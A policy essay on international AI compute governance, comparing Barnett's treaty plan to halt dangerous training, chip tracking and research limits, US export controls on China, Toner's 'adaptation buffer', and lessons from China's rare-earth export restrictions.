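Barnett's plan follows the treaty. Governments would ban training above a threshold and move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centres. Inspectors and devices on the chips would check for forbidden training. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that undermined the limits, and let rival states verify all of this. People could keep using existing models. Barnett wants to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because running a finished model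 takes so few chips.

He identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose this option and rates how reversible each would be.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and heavier use of inference | Training across many sites; failure of research limits | |
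| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Everything in the first column is knowledge or software. A government that loses track of chips can search for them, at great expense, but it can't make researchers forget an algorithm. It can't reliably recall a model either. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, so even an honest developer could not prove to a foreign government that it had deleted them all. Chip controls therefore protect against the irreversible losses only indirectly, by making the dangerous model harder to train.

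The pathways also reinforce one another. According to Barnett's table, eight of the other pathways could directly lead to someone training a dangerous model. A developer needs only one gap in the government's barriers.

Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and therefore argues that governments should act early. Taken alone, that reasoning could justify restrictions at any time, since the danger point is always unknown. He partly answers this objection by recommending measures he considers cheap, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, and leaving the decision about whether to halt for later.

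### Concentrated supply and restricted research

Barnett treats the narrow supply chain as an asset that governments should preserve. He would use export controls to keep chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. He also wants small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of owning chips.

China's effort to build its own machines threatens this plan, but less than it threatens a control meant to preserve an American lead. China's factories would be additional sites to inspect if it joined the treaty, but would provide a way around it if China stayed out, so the political agreement matters more than the number of suppliers.

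Timing is a harder problem because, Ansari finds, the devices a treaty would most need are the least developed. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. If work had begun in 2026, they would be common between about 2031 and 2034, by which time China may have its own EUV machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes even more ambitious chips that stop working when they reach a limit. Existing tools are weaker. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to hide their training. As a last resort, Barnett suggests, countries could switch their chips off and let rivals confirm it, but they would lose the benefits of existing AI.

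Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken all the other limits. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also worry about sudden jumps and about new kinds of AI that need little compute.

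They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban. Inspectors could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. But much of this research needs few chips, and published ideas spread easily, as the American government learned when it failed to contain the RSA algorithm. Interviews would also miss research done by AI systems, as Barnett acknowledges.

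The plan would have large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from better AI, harm to industry and financial markets, possible leaks of sensitive information and the end of the American lead. A piece published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, objects more broadly to such extraordinary measures. It argues that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a genuine physical bottleneck. Scher and colleagues reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Most of the disagreement over whether the drawbacks are acceptable depends on that estimate, and readers who think it much too high have little reason to accept the plan.

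Critics also fear that the plan would concentrate power. It would give governments authority to track researchers and monitor computing, with the United States and China at the head of the governing council. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might otherwise control a superintelligent system. This is a serious reply only if such a system is close. Favoring large cloud companies, as Barnett prefers, would also make a few firms more powerful, even though he lists the influence of AI companies among the things that could make restraint politically impossible.

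### What to do with the delay

Supporters of tighter controls want to preserve the American lead while it lasts. Their case is strongest for people who expect the next few years to be decisive. At a Senate committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Scott wants Congress to add several export-control proposals to the annual defence bill (transcript by Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026).

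Nvidia's Jensen Huang would rather sell chips to China under licence. He said that about half the world's AI researchers are there and that it is a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune, 2025). Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so sales create some dependence. Huang also hopes for influence outside China. He said in an interview quoted by Big Technology that AI models spreading around the world would run best on American technology if developers had built them on it.

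This policy is hard to carry out because Beijing prefers domestic chips, as *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (Associated Press, 2026) also describes. Huang's own statements also weaken his case. In May 2026 he said that China had "all the chips they need" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). If so, further sales would create little dependence. But the shortages at DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest he was wrong, in which case further sales would help Chinese developers catch up.

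American companies also argue that China will supply any country the United States turns away. Toner dismissed this in an interview for 80,000 Hours, agreeing with her interviewer that China couldn't supply other countries because it couldn't make enough chips for itself. Huang says Huawei now exports its technology, but customers in China are waiting more than a year for chips, so it can't have many to spare.

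Toner proposes using the delay to prepare society. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide spread. During that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help operators of power grids and other critical systems improve their security. She supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the open release of new capabilities. She also wants better forecasts, so preparation can start earlier.

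The buffer may be too short for adaptation. Toner wrote in 2025 that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within only a couple of years. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. These open-weight models are too large for a home computer, but a criminal group could rent a server to run one. Rebuilding the security of a power grid takes far longer than four months. Toner admits very fast progress could defeat her strategy, and she is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

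The purpose of an agreement would be to change what governments want. Kemp drew a similar lesson from uranium enrichment, where most countries able to build a nuclear weapon have chosen not to. Governments pursue advanced AI partly because they fear that a rival will get it first, and mutual inspections could reduce that fear, though commercial motives would remain. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign their treaty today, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a chip is computing.

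A government could tighten controls and use the delay to improve its defences and negotiate. Toner thinks export controls are a fairly realistic way to limit how many developers can build the largest clusters. Selling advanced chips fits badly with these other policies because it shortens the delay they rely on.

### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the chip controls are self-defeating because they push Chinese firms towards local suppliers, creating the rival the United States fears. He adds that the controls can work only if they cover more and more of the digital economy. The record since 2022 supports this second claim, as Washington extended its rules from the fastest chips to slower ones and then to rented ones. Nanos and colleagues expect further legislation.

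His first claim should be judged against what would have happened otherwise, because a chokepoint also weakens when it isn't used. China had been funding its chip industry since 2014. If, for illustration, China would have needed 15 years to replace foreign chipmaking tools without a control and needs ten with one, the United States gives up five years of possible leverage by using the chokepoint, but delays China during the other ten. Waiting would be better only if some later moment mattered much more. Sastry and colleagues report that some critics take roughly that view, arguing that the United States imposed the controls too early and should have kept China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate.

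Barnett's plan faces the same difficulty. He wants the supply chain to be concentrated when governments decide to restrain AI, yet the export controls he recommends to preserve that concentration give China another reason to build its own supply chain. Leaky controls are the worst choice, because they give China that reason without delaying it much. American policy came close to this between 2022 and 2025.

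China's experience with its own chokepoint suggests that a country can use one without losing it. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. It mined about 97% of the world's supply at the time. Japan and others paid for mines elsewhere, and China's share of mining has since fallen to roughly 70%. But China still refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, because refining is dirty and difficult, and other countries found it much harder to replace than mining. China could therefore use the chokepoint again fifteen years later.

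China has restricted mineral exports partly in retaliation for American trade measures. After the United States tightened its chip controls, China began requiring export licences in 2023 for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of seven rare earths and magnets made from them, and some carmakers had to halt production within weeks. In October it announced much broader rules, which also threatened chipmakers because their machines contain rare-earth magnets. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce under which each side suspended a measure for a year. China suspended the October rules, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of the companies on its list.

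This gave the United States more to lose from using its controls, and Washington suspended one of them, although none of this gave China an EUV machine or a new source of high-bandwidth memory. A government can therefore lose the benefit of a chokepoint for political reasons even when its rival has no technical way around it.
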